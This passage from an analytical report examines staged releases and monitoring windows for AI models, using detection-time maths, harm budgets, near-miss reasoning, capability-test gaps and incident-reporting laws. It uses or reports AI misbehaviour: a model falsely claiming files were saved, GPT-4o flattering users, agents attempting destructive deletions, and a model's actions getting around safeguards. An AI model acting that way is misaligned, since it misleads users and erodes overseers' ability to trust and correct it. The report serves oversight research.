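Suppose instead that the new model handles only 1% of conversations, or 100,000 a day. The operator can grade 500,000 conversations a day, so it grades all of the new model's. The fault occurs once every two days and the grader catches 80% of cases, so the first catch takes 2.5 days on average, five times as long as before. But only 1.25 cases have occurred by then, and one more follows during the response, for a total of about two instead of 125. An operator that judged its monitoring by detection latency alone would therefore prefer the larger release,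 even though it does far more harm.

The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

| Share of conversations | Graded fraction | Average time to first catch | Cases by then | Cases in a two-day response | Time for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 25 days | 1.25 | 0.1 | 75 days |
| 1% | 100% | 2.5 days | 1.25 | 1 | 7.5 days |
| 5% | 100% | 12 hours | 1.25 | 5 | 1.5 days |
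| 20% | 25% | 12 hours | 5 | 20 | 1.5 days |
| 100% | 5% | 12 hours | 25 | 100 | 1.5 days |

At 5%, the new model's conversations use up the grading capacity exactly. A larger stage does more harm without detecting the fault any sooner, and a smaller one leaves some of the capacity idle. The operator in the example should therefore do most of its watching at around 5%, where it finds the fault as quickly as in a full release with a twentieth of the harm. (If it also grades a control group, the best share is smaller.)

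Staging helps much less if the operator keeps grading only 5% of the new model's conversations. At 1% exposure, the operator would read 5,000 conversations a day, and the first catch would take 50 days on average. There would still be 25 cases before that catch, since that number does not depend on exposure. Staging would reduce only the cases that occur during the response, from 100 to one. The rest of the reduction in the table comes from concentrating the grading on the new model.

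Staging also limits the harm a common fault does while the developer responds to it. A fault in one of every 1,000 conversations would cause 200 cases in two days at 1% exposure, compared with 20,000 at full exposure. The grader would catch such a fault within about 20 minutes at 1%, so even a stage of a few hours is useful.

### How long a stage must last

To have a 95% chance of at least one flag, a stage must last long enough to produce three on average. At 1% exposure, the file-saving fault produces 0.4 flags a day, so the stage must last 7.5 days. For a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, it must last 37 days. At 5% exposure, the stage must last 1.5 days for the file-saving fault and 7.5 days for the one-in-a-million fault.

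A 95% chance of catching a fault may not be enough, because the fault does its full damage in the one release in twenty where it is missed. Suppose the operator runs a 1% stage for 7.5 days and then releases the model to everyone. A model with the file-saving fault will cause 8.4 cases on average, about three quarters of them from releases in which the stage missed the fault. A 5% stage lasting three days would lower the average to 6.5 cases, because it would miss the fault only once in 400 releases. It would also take less than half the time.

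The operator can combine the two. With 2.5 days at 1% followed by three days at 5%, the average falls to 3.8 cases. The small stage is even more useful against common faults. The grader finds these quickly, and they would do five times as much harm while the operator responds if the release started at 5%.

Staging helps much less when a fault causes only a small rise in the rate at which the grader flags conversations. If the grader already flags one conversation in 10,000, the file-saving fault takes about 110 days to detect, and a 5% stage would have to last just as long to reveal it. The stage would cut the number of cases in that time from about 5,500 to 275, but few companies would hold back a model for nearly four months, so such faults will usually reach all users.

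### Letting early results set the next stage

Most companies choose their stages by rough guidelines. Li and colleagues propose an algorithm that calculates the size of each stage from the results so far and aims to keep the release within a harm budget, which is a limit on its total harm. The harm is the difference between how users fared with the new version and how they would have fared with the old one, added up over everyone who got the new version. The algorithm uses the control group to estimate how those users would have fared with the old version, since nobody can observe this directly.

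The operator chooses the budget and the risk it will accept of exceeding it, say 5%. It then divides this risk among the stages. If it plans T stages and treats them equally,

**risk allowed per stage = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1/T)**

which comes to 0.51% for each of ten stages. The operator can also keep some of the risk or the budget for later, for instance if it expects to repair the new version along the way.

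Before each stage, the algorithm forecasts the total harm by the end of that stage for any number of new users. The forecast has an average and a standard deviation, which come from a Bayesian estimate that the algorithm updates after every stage. It picks the largest number of users for which

**expected total harm + z × standard deviation ≤ harm budget**

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal distribution exceeds only with the allowed probability (2.57 for 0.51%). This amounts to a quadratic equation in the number of users, so the algorithm can solve it directly without running simulations. It never gives the new version to more than half of the users, because two equal groups make the comparison most precise. If no number of users satisfies the condition, nobody gets the new version in that stage.

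In Li and colleagues' simulations, 500 users arrive at each of ten stages. With a budget of 500 units of harm and a 5% risk, their formula allows only 13 users in the first stage, because there is almost no data on the new version. If users lose one unit each on average, the second and third stages have about 140 users each, since the estimate of harm has become much more precise. By the fourth stage, more than half of the budget is gone, so the number drops to about 35.

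So the algorithm keeps exposing people to a version it already estimates to be harmful, as long as the budget allows. This may be reasonable when the harm is a slightly slower website and the developers are still improving it. If the harm could be lost files or worse, an operator would want to combine the budget with a test that stops the release, as Netflix's does.

In 5,000 simulated releases for each of several kinds of data, about 1.2% exceeded the budget, below the 5% limit. The algorithm failed to keep releases within budget when the new version's effects got worse with every stage, because it forecasts each stage from the earlier ones. Li and colleagues also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where data scientists had chosen the stages without an explicit budget. The data scientists' choices roughly matched what the algorithm would do if it saved much of its budget for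 later stages. This comparison is only a rough check, because its individual data were simulated from group averages.

The earlier paper *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) also calculates each stage from a tolerated risk and stops at half of the users. It leaves the last step, from 50% to 100%, to a separate calculation of how much data the comparison needs.

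### A simpler rule for rare faults

The basic version of Li and colleagues' algorithm is unsuitable for very rare faults. It estimates how much outcomes vary from the data of earlier stages. If no case has appeared yet, the estimated variation is zero, so the algorithm sees no risk and moves straight to half of the users. (The paper includes an extension to other kinds of data.)

The rule of three, which puts the misbehaviour rate below 3/n after n clean effective conversations, offers a simple alternative. The operator can decide how many cases it would accept during the response and limit the next stage accordingly:

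**largest daily exposure ≈ accepted cases × effective conversations so far / (3 × response lag in days)**

Suppose the example service accepts up to 100 cases during its two-day response and starts with one day at 0.1%. That day gives 8,000 effective conversations. If they are clean, the rule allows 1.3% on the second day. If each later day is also clean, it allows 19% on the third, 86% on the fourth and everyone on the fifth.

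If the service accepts only ten cases, full release has to wait until day 21. The new model reaches 9% of conversations by day 7. After that, the service can add only 400,000 effective conversations a day, and it needs 6 million in total. More grading would shorten this schedule. A faster response would too, because halving the response lag doubles the exposure the rule allows.

### When early users differ from later ones

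All these calculations assume that the early users are a random sample of all users, but AI developers often choose them in other ways. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it gave access to a limited group of trusted partners through its programming interface and coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* states that the model was not available in ChatGPT during the preview. A fault that arises when people discuss their health or relationships would probably have been much rarer among those partners than among the public.

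If early users run into the file-saving fault a tenth as often as other users, a 7.5-day stage at 1% exposure has only a 26% chance of catching it. The operator would then probably release the model to people who are ten times as likely to lose a file.

Early users can also be unusually active. If the first 1% of users are enthusiasts who hold five times as many conversations as other people, they account for nearly 5% of all conversations. The stage and the harm done during it are then nearly five times as large as expected. An operator should therefore measure its stages in conversations rather than users.

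Choosing users at random avoids both problems. If that is impossible, the operator can compare the early conversations with its ordinary traffic by language, subject and tool, and grade more of the underrepresented kinds. It cannot learn about a group with no early users this way, so that group's first days with the model should count as a new first stage, however long others have used it.

### Faults that appear only at scale

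Some faults depend on how many people have the new model. Li and colleagues' method assumes that one user's results do not depend on whether other users have the new version. This assumption is often untrue of AI models, because people copy each other's prompts and one person's AI agent may negotiate with another's.

Suppose a fault occurs only when two agents running the new model interact, and that it would cause 50 cases a day in a full release. If 1% of users have the new model and agents interact at random, only one interaction in 10,000 is between two agents running it. The fault would then occur about once in 200 days, and no stage of reasonable length would reveal it. At 50% exposure, it would occur 12 or 13 times a day. The operator can find such a fault earlier by giving the new model to everyone in a few workplaces, so that their agents interact with each other.

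That would not help with faults that come from high volume, such as errors on overloaded servers, or from sudden popularity. The number of images Grok made grew fourteenfold after Elon Musk shared one of them, and a quiet trial with 1% of users would not have shown demand on that scale. To catch these faults, an operator has to keep watching closely after the last step, when it may be tempted to move its graders to the next model.

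### What waiting costs

A slow release also delays users' access to the new model's improvements. Li and colleagues point out that the lost benefit adds up quickly at companies that release thousands of features a year. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the US government's request, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such restrictions should not become the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

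The operator can compare the harm from delaying the new model with the harm the delay prevents by counting the people who lose files in each case. Suppose the old model has a fault that destroys ten users' files a day, and the new model fixes it. If a stage keeps 99% of conversations on the old model for 7.5 days, 74 people lose files because of the delay. The stage protects about 117 people if the new model has the file-saving fault from the running example, and nobody if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if that fault is at least 64% likely. With 5% of conversations on the new model for three days, 28 or 29 people lose files because of the delay and the stage protects about 118 if the fault is present, so it is worthwhile if the fault is at least 24% likely.

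The case for waiting is stronger when the operator also considers more common faults. A fault in one of every 1,000 conversations would cause about 19,000 fewer cases if the operator caught it at 5% exposure instead of after a full release. Even a 1% chance of such a fault would justify the three days. But the operator could catch it within a few hours, so this is a much stronger reason to have an early stage than to make it long.

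### How OpenAI has staged its releases

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update over two days that made GPT-4o flatter its users. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, use by the company's staff and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

The staff stage had already proved useful that year with the model for long-running tasks, whose failures led OpenAI to pause access. Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Limited use over a few weeks can't rule out rare failures, but OpenAI had not yet expanded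 access based on that evidence.

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with trusted partners on 26 June 2026 to learn whether its safeguards prevented misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. Public access followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), so the preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI's announcement called the group small but did not give its size, which strongly affects the chance of catching a fault. In the example service, if the grader read everything, a 13-day stage would have a 99% chance of catching the file-saving fault at 1% of conversations, but only a 41% chance at 0.1%.

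OpenAI has also staged releases by subscription plan. It introduced GPT-6.1 Sol to Pro subscribers first, and then to the Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans (OpenAI, 2026). Each step brings in people who use the model differently, so a fault that mainly affects schools could stay hidden until the last step. The rollout of GPT-6.1 Terra covered all of these plans and reached accounts gradually, according to OpenAI's release notes of 26 October 2026.

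Notebookcheck (2026) reported that the public release of GPT-5.6 took only about 24 hours worldwide. A rollout this short can still limit the harm from common faults. Suppose the example service moves everyone to a new model at an even pace over 24 hours. The grader would catch a fault that occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations after about 20 minutes, when the new model handles 1.4% of conversations. If the operator stops expanding the rollout immediately, about 280 cases would occur during the two-day response instead of 20,000. The file-saving fault would take just over half a day to catch on average, and by then the new model would usually be handling a large part of the traffic.

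## How should a monitoring window be set when harm is severe, growing or irreversible?

Every extra day of watching a new model before full release has a downside, so the right number of days depends on how bad the possible harm is, whether it grows while nobody notices, and whether anyone can undo it.

### Putting a price on delay

Most of the detectors described earlier start from a tolerated rate of false alarms and then keep the delay as short as possible. In the early 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev instead put both errors into one sum. In the notation of *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026), it is

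**cost = probability of a false alarm + c × expected delay**

where c is the cost of one day's delay divided by the cost of a false alarm. The calculation also needs a prior for when the fault begins. The usual one gives some probability that the fault is there from the start and a constant chance per day that it begins later. This suits an AI model, which may be faulty at launch or go wrong after an update.

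Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm once the probability that the fault has begun, given all the data so far, passes a fixed threshold (*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) gives the details). The threshold depends on c. When false alarms are costly compared with a day's delay, the cost is lowest when

**accepted probability of a false alarm ≈ c / information per day**

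because beyond that point, the time spent gathering more evidence costs more than the false alarms it prevents.

Suppose that users would lose 50,000 hours of work if the operator withdrew a sound model, and that false claims about saved files destroy 50 hours of work a day, so c is 0.001. If true flags average two a day and mistaken ones one a day, the grader provides 1.30 nats of information a day, and the operator should accept a false-alarm risk of about one in 1,300. If each lost file destroyed ten hours of work instead of one, the acceptable risk would rise to one in 130, and the signal would come about 1.8 days sooner. The operator can therefore derive its false-alarm limit from the hours of work at stake instead of adopting a conventional 5%.

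### Steady harm and a clean window

For harm that accumulates at a steady rate, the operator can decide when to end a window by tracking how likely the fault still is. Each clean day makes it less likely, by Bayes' rule:

**probability of the fault after a clean window = prior × e^(−m) / (prior × e^(−m) + 1 − prior)**

where m is the number of catches the operator would have expected if the fault were present.

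If 1% of conversations go to the new model and all of them are graded, the operator would expect to catch the file-saving fault 0.4 times a day, or three times in 7.5 days. If the operator initially put the probability that the fault was present at 10%, 7.5 days without a catch would lower it to about 0.55%. An operator that started at 50% would still be at 4.7%. For a fault ten times rarer, the same window would lower a 10% probability only to 7.6%.

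Another day of watching is worthwhile while

**probability of the fault × expected catches per day × harm avoided by a catch > cost of a day's delay**

In the example, catching the misbehaviour at 1% exposure saves about 124 of the 125 files that would be lost in a full release. If each day of waiting harms users as much as one lost file, the operator should stop waiting when its belief that the model misbehaves falls to 2%. Starting from 10%, that takes about four days. If each case were a hundred times as severe, the window should last about 16 days, which is only about four times as long because belief falls exponentially.

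The rule can also justify a short window where a fixed one would be too long. When the old model destroys ten files a day that the new one would save, a fixed 7.5-day stage is worthwhile only if the fault is at least 64% likely, as calculated earlier. The first day alone is worthwhile if the fault is more than 20% likely. Each later day loses another ten files but is much less likely to reveal the fault.

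If the fault can also begin after launch, the operator's estimate of the chance that it is present does not fall to zero. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that an update introduces the fault, and monitoring catches it an average of 0.4 times a day once it is there. The estimate then levels off at about 2.5%, however many days pass without a catch. A longer window can't lower it further, so some monitoring has to continue after full release.

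### When harm grows

A linear cost treats the tenth day of delay as no worse than the first. Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, replaced it with a cost that compounds. Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, writes this as

**cost = probability of a false alarm + c × expected value of (e^(growth rate × delay) − 1)**

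and shows that it turns into Shiryaev's version as the growth rate approaches zero. Halme and Koivunen recommend the exponential form for changes that set off a cascade, as in power grids or health care.

Poor found that under this penalty the ordinary CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best test. Average harm can depend mostly on the rare cases in which detection takes longest. For example, a model might put a wrong figure in a report that people then copy into other documents, so that the damage doubles every day without giving the grader any more conversations to catch. With two catches a day, the damage grows by about half, on average, before the first catch. With 0.4 catches a day, the chance that the grader has still caught nothing falls by only a third each day while the damage doubles, so the average damage grows without limit. Real damage eventually stops growing, but the longest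 delays would still account for most of it.

A small first stage protects less against harm of this kind than it did against lost files. At 1% exposure, the damage starts at a hundredth of what a full release would initially cause, but if it doubles daily, it reaches that full-release starting level in just under a week.

The best test under Poor's penalty is a modified CUSUM. Beibel's solution to the Bayesian version gives extra weight to the possibility that the fault began long ago, because an old fault would have done the most harm. Dayanik and Bayraktar solved the same problem for counts of events, such as flags, whose rate changes at an unknown time.

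Growth in the number of cases is easier to handle, because the grader has more of them to find. If the file-saving fault begins at one case a day and doubles daily as users share the prompt that triggers it, 25 cases still occur on average before the grader catches one. That takes about four days, by which time there are about 18 new cases a day. If the response takes another three days, new cases rise eightfold to nearly 150 a day, and the total reaches about 210.

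Cutting the response time to one day would reduce the total to about 51. To achieve the same with better detection alone, the operator would have to grade 24% of conversations instead of 5%. Doubling the share of conversations graded reduces the total about as much as responding one day sooner, because the operator catches the fault roughly one doubling earlier.

### A single irreversible event

Some failures do all their harm at once. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its records, or gives someone the missing step in making a weapon, even a perfect grader that reads the conversation a minute later is too late. Monitoring can prevent such an event only if it detects something less harmful first and somebody acts on it.

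Engineers call such events near misses or precursors. An agent might try to delete the records but lack permission, for instance. If near misses and disasters occur independently at steady rates, the chance that a disaster comes before the first near miss the operator catches is

**1 / (1 + near misses per disaster × graded fraction × sensitivity)**

With 100 near misses per disaster, the chance is 20% with the example's grader and 1.2% if that grader reads everything. A smaller stage or a rarer fault doesn't change these figures, because it makes near misses and disasters rarer in the same proportion.

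A small stage does lower the chance of a disaster during the response. If a full release would cause one disaster a day on average, there is an 86% chance of at least one during a two-day response. At 1% exposure, the chance is 2%.

Preventive controls have to stop the harm that monitoring cannot catch in time. They can also supply the near misses that monitoring needs. If a permission check blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous actions and logs each attempt, the operator's first evidence of the fault has a 99% chance of being a blocked attempt rather than a disaster. That evidence is useful only if somebody has decided beforehand what it should trigger, and the alert before the Hugging Face breach, for example, did not stop the evaluation.

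Near misses can also mislead. People who work on the safety of self-driving vehicles call such proxies "leading indicators". Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, say the main difficulty is working out how these indicators relate to actual accidents. If a new model reaches the same dangerous result in a way the permission check does not cover, the number of blocked attempts will fall while the danger rises.

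The nuclear industry has dealt with this uncertainty by limiting how much it relies on any one program. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites British guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that had to be safer than that needed separate and redundant safety mechanisms.

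### How far past safe operation can be trusted

When a model has run for months without a disaster, it is tempting to conclude that it is safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a clean record supports by itself. For an observer with no other knowledge,

**probability of no failure in the next period t = clean time so far / (clean time so far + t)**

so there is only a 50:50 chance that the system will run without failure for as long again. In the example, a clean 7.5-day stage at 1% exposure amounts to 600,000 fully examined conversations. The full service handles that many in under an hour and a half, so the clean stage gives only even odds of getting through the first hour and a half after full release.

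Stronger forecasts require evidence besides a clean period. In the method of Bishop and colleagues, the assessor starts with one estimate, the probability that the system has no fault of the relevant kind. If there is a fault, the method assumes the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. An assessor who was 82% confident at the start that there was no fault can, after a clean period, be 95% confident of no failure over the same amount of future use. Starting at 92% gives the same confidence over five times as much use. Extending it to a hundred times as much requires starting at about 95%, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

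This horizon is an amount of use, so a growing deployment reaches it sooner. In Bishop and colleagues' example, a factory tries out five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The clean trial would support ten more years without the expansion, but only ten months with it. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. For the AI service, a horizon of five times the clean 7.5-day stage would last 37.5 more days at 1% exposure but only nine hours at full exposure.

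A single mishap removes the confidence entirely. Bishop and colleagues also think it plausible that a very simple system has a substantial chance of being free of faults, but generally not a system that depends heavily on machine learning. Their argument would therefore apply better to a simple permission check than to the model it restricts.

Aviation works in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that about 1,000 test flights cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe over the hundred million or more flights of its life. They may be enough to justify flying a small fleet for six months, and those flights then supply the evidence for flying a larger fleet for the next six months.

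In those first months, most of the estimated risk comes from the chance that the safety assessment is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a system whose assessors are 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion uses, but which might fail once in 1,000 if they are mistaken. The upper bound on its risk is about one in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt. Proving a lower failure rate under the original assumptions would barely lower that bound. Early monitoring is valuable because it can test whether those assumptions are badly wrong.

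Updating a model weakens the evidence from its earlier record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a self-driving vehicle that had operated safely in winter and now had to operate in summer. Although the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provided only about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones. More winter driving would have added little, because doubt about whether the seasons were comparable limited the forecast.

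That example changes only the surroundings, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. An updated AI model could differ from its predecessor more than summer differs from winter. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They report that in some large systems, engineers reached a point where another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

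If an operator updates its model every month, old evidence is most useful for judging the parts of the system that have not changed. A year of blocked attempts gives some evidence of how well a permission check works, if the check stayed the same throughout, but much weaker evidence of how often the next model will try to get past it.

### Gaps between tests

Developers also test what a model can do, to find dangers before any misuse or accident. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) simulates how such tests can miss the moment when AI systems become too dangerous. The systems move up a ten-point scale of danger, on which the threshold for being too dangerous is five. Tests cover different parts of the scale, and the estimate of danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

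When fairly weak tests covered the whole scale evenly, the chance of never noticing that a system had crossed the threshold was just under 10%. That chance rose to 40% when testing became much sparser above level six. If developers had no tests for the levels around the threshold, they had no chance of noticing the crossing until systems reached the next level with tests. These figures illustrate how gaps in testing can hide a crossing and do not describe any real set of tests.

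Gaps of this kind are likely when money is short, because the hardest tests cost the most. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) found in data from tests of AI agents that the cost of running a task roughly doubles when the task takes a person twice as long. Bova then simulated evaluators who drop the hardest tasks first to stay within a budget. When they summed scores weighted by difficulty, dropping those tasks lowered the total a dangerous system could reach, so they noticed late or never that it had crossed the threshold.

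The delay disappeared when the simulated evaluators used METR's method, which fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve can be extended beyond the remaining tasks, but this assumes that performance on harder tasks follows the same curve, which may not hold if a dangerous ability appears suddenly.

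Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. Developers who test only near the current level can fall further behind with each generation. If they test only at the threshold for severe dangers, they may not notice systems approaching it until there is no time to prepare.

### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents.

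| Law | Deadline for reporting | What starts the clock | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining, or learning, that an incident has occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the incident | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
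| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | 2 August 2025 |

The later EU dates come from an amendment in force since July 2026, according to The National Law Review. New York's governor signed the final changes to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the Act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days.

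Accounts differ on what starts New York's clock. Berman and Oberfield (2025), writing in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* before the final amendment, said it starts when an incident is determined to have occurred. According to CIO Dive, it starts when the developer learns of the incident. The difference could be weeks if a company strongly suspects an incident but is slow to reach a formal conclusion.

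None of these laws limits how long detection can take. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but does not say how soon they must find a fault. A developer that discovers an incident after six months and reports it the next day has met its deadline. A developer that grades very little traffic will find fewer incidents to report, so reporting deadlines alone give it no reason to grade more.

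A fixed limit on detection time would be hard to write, because nobody can guarantee to find a fault of unknown rarity within, say, 30 days. Lawmakers could instead require that a minimum fraction of outputs be graded, or that the grader's sensitivity be measured regularly. Reports under New York's law may at least show how long detection takes, since according to IRMI they must include the date of the incident, which officials can compare with the date of the report.

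### The case for waiting and the case for release

The argument for a longer window is strongest when the harm is irreversible. A company can still release a model after a month's delay, but it cannot bring back someone who died or recall dangerous instructions that people have already copied. The safety assessment may also be wrong in ways the assessors did not consider, in which case the prior used to calculate the window is too low. Under the stopping rule above, guarding against harm a hundred times as severe adds less than two weeks to the window. The developer gains from an early release, while the people who would suffer the harm usually have no say in the date.

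Those who favour a faster release can reply that waiting is certain to harm users by keeping a better tool from them, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never occur. Testers also find fewer new problems with each extra day, and even a long trial gives false reassurance if it never includes the unusual uses that cause the worst failures. If a careful company waits while a careless rival releases, users may move to the rival, so the delay protects fewer people than planned.

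The case for release is stronger for faults like the false claims about saved files. The harm is limited, the operator can quickly return to the old model, and a few days at 5% exposure reveal most of the problems that a longer stage would.

When harm is irreversible, a longer monitoring window is worthwhile only if near misses are common enough to appear in the extra days and the operator logs them. If a disaster would come without warning, a 90-day window carries the same risk as a nine-day window that covers the same number of conversations. In that case, the operator would do better to spend the time attacking its own safeguards, and to withhold the dangerous tool or permission until the safeguards withstand those attacks.
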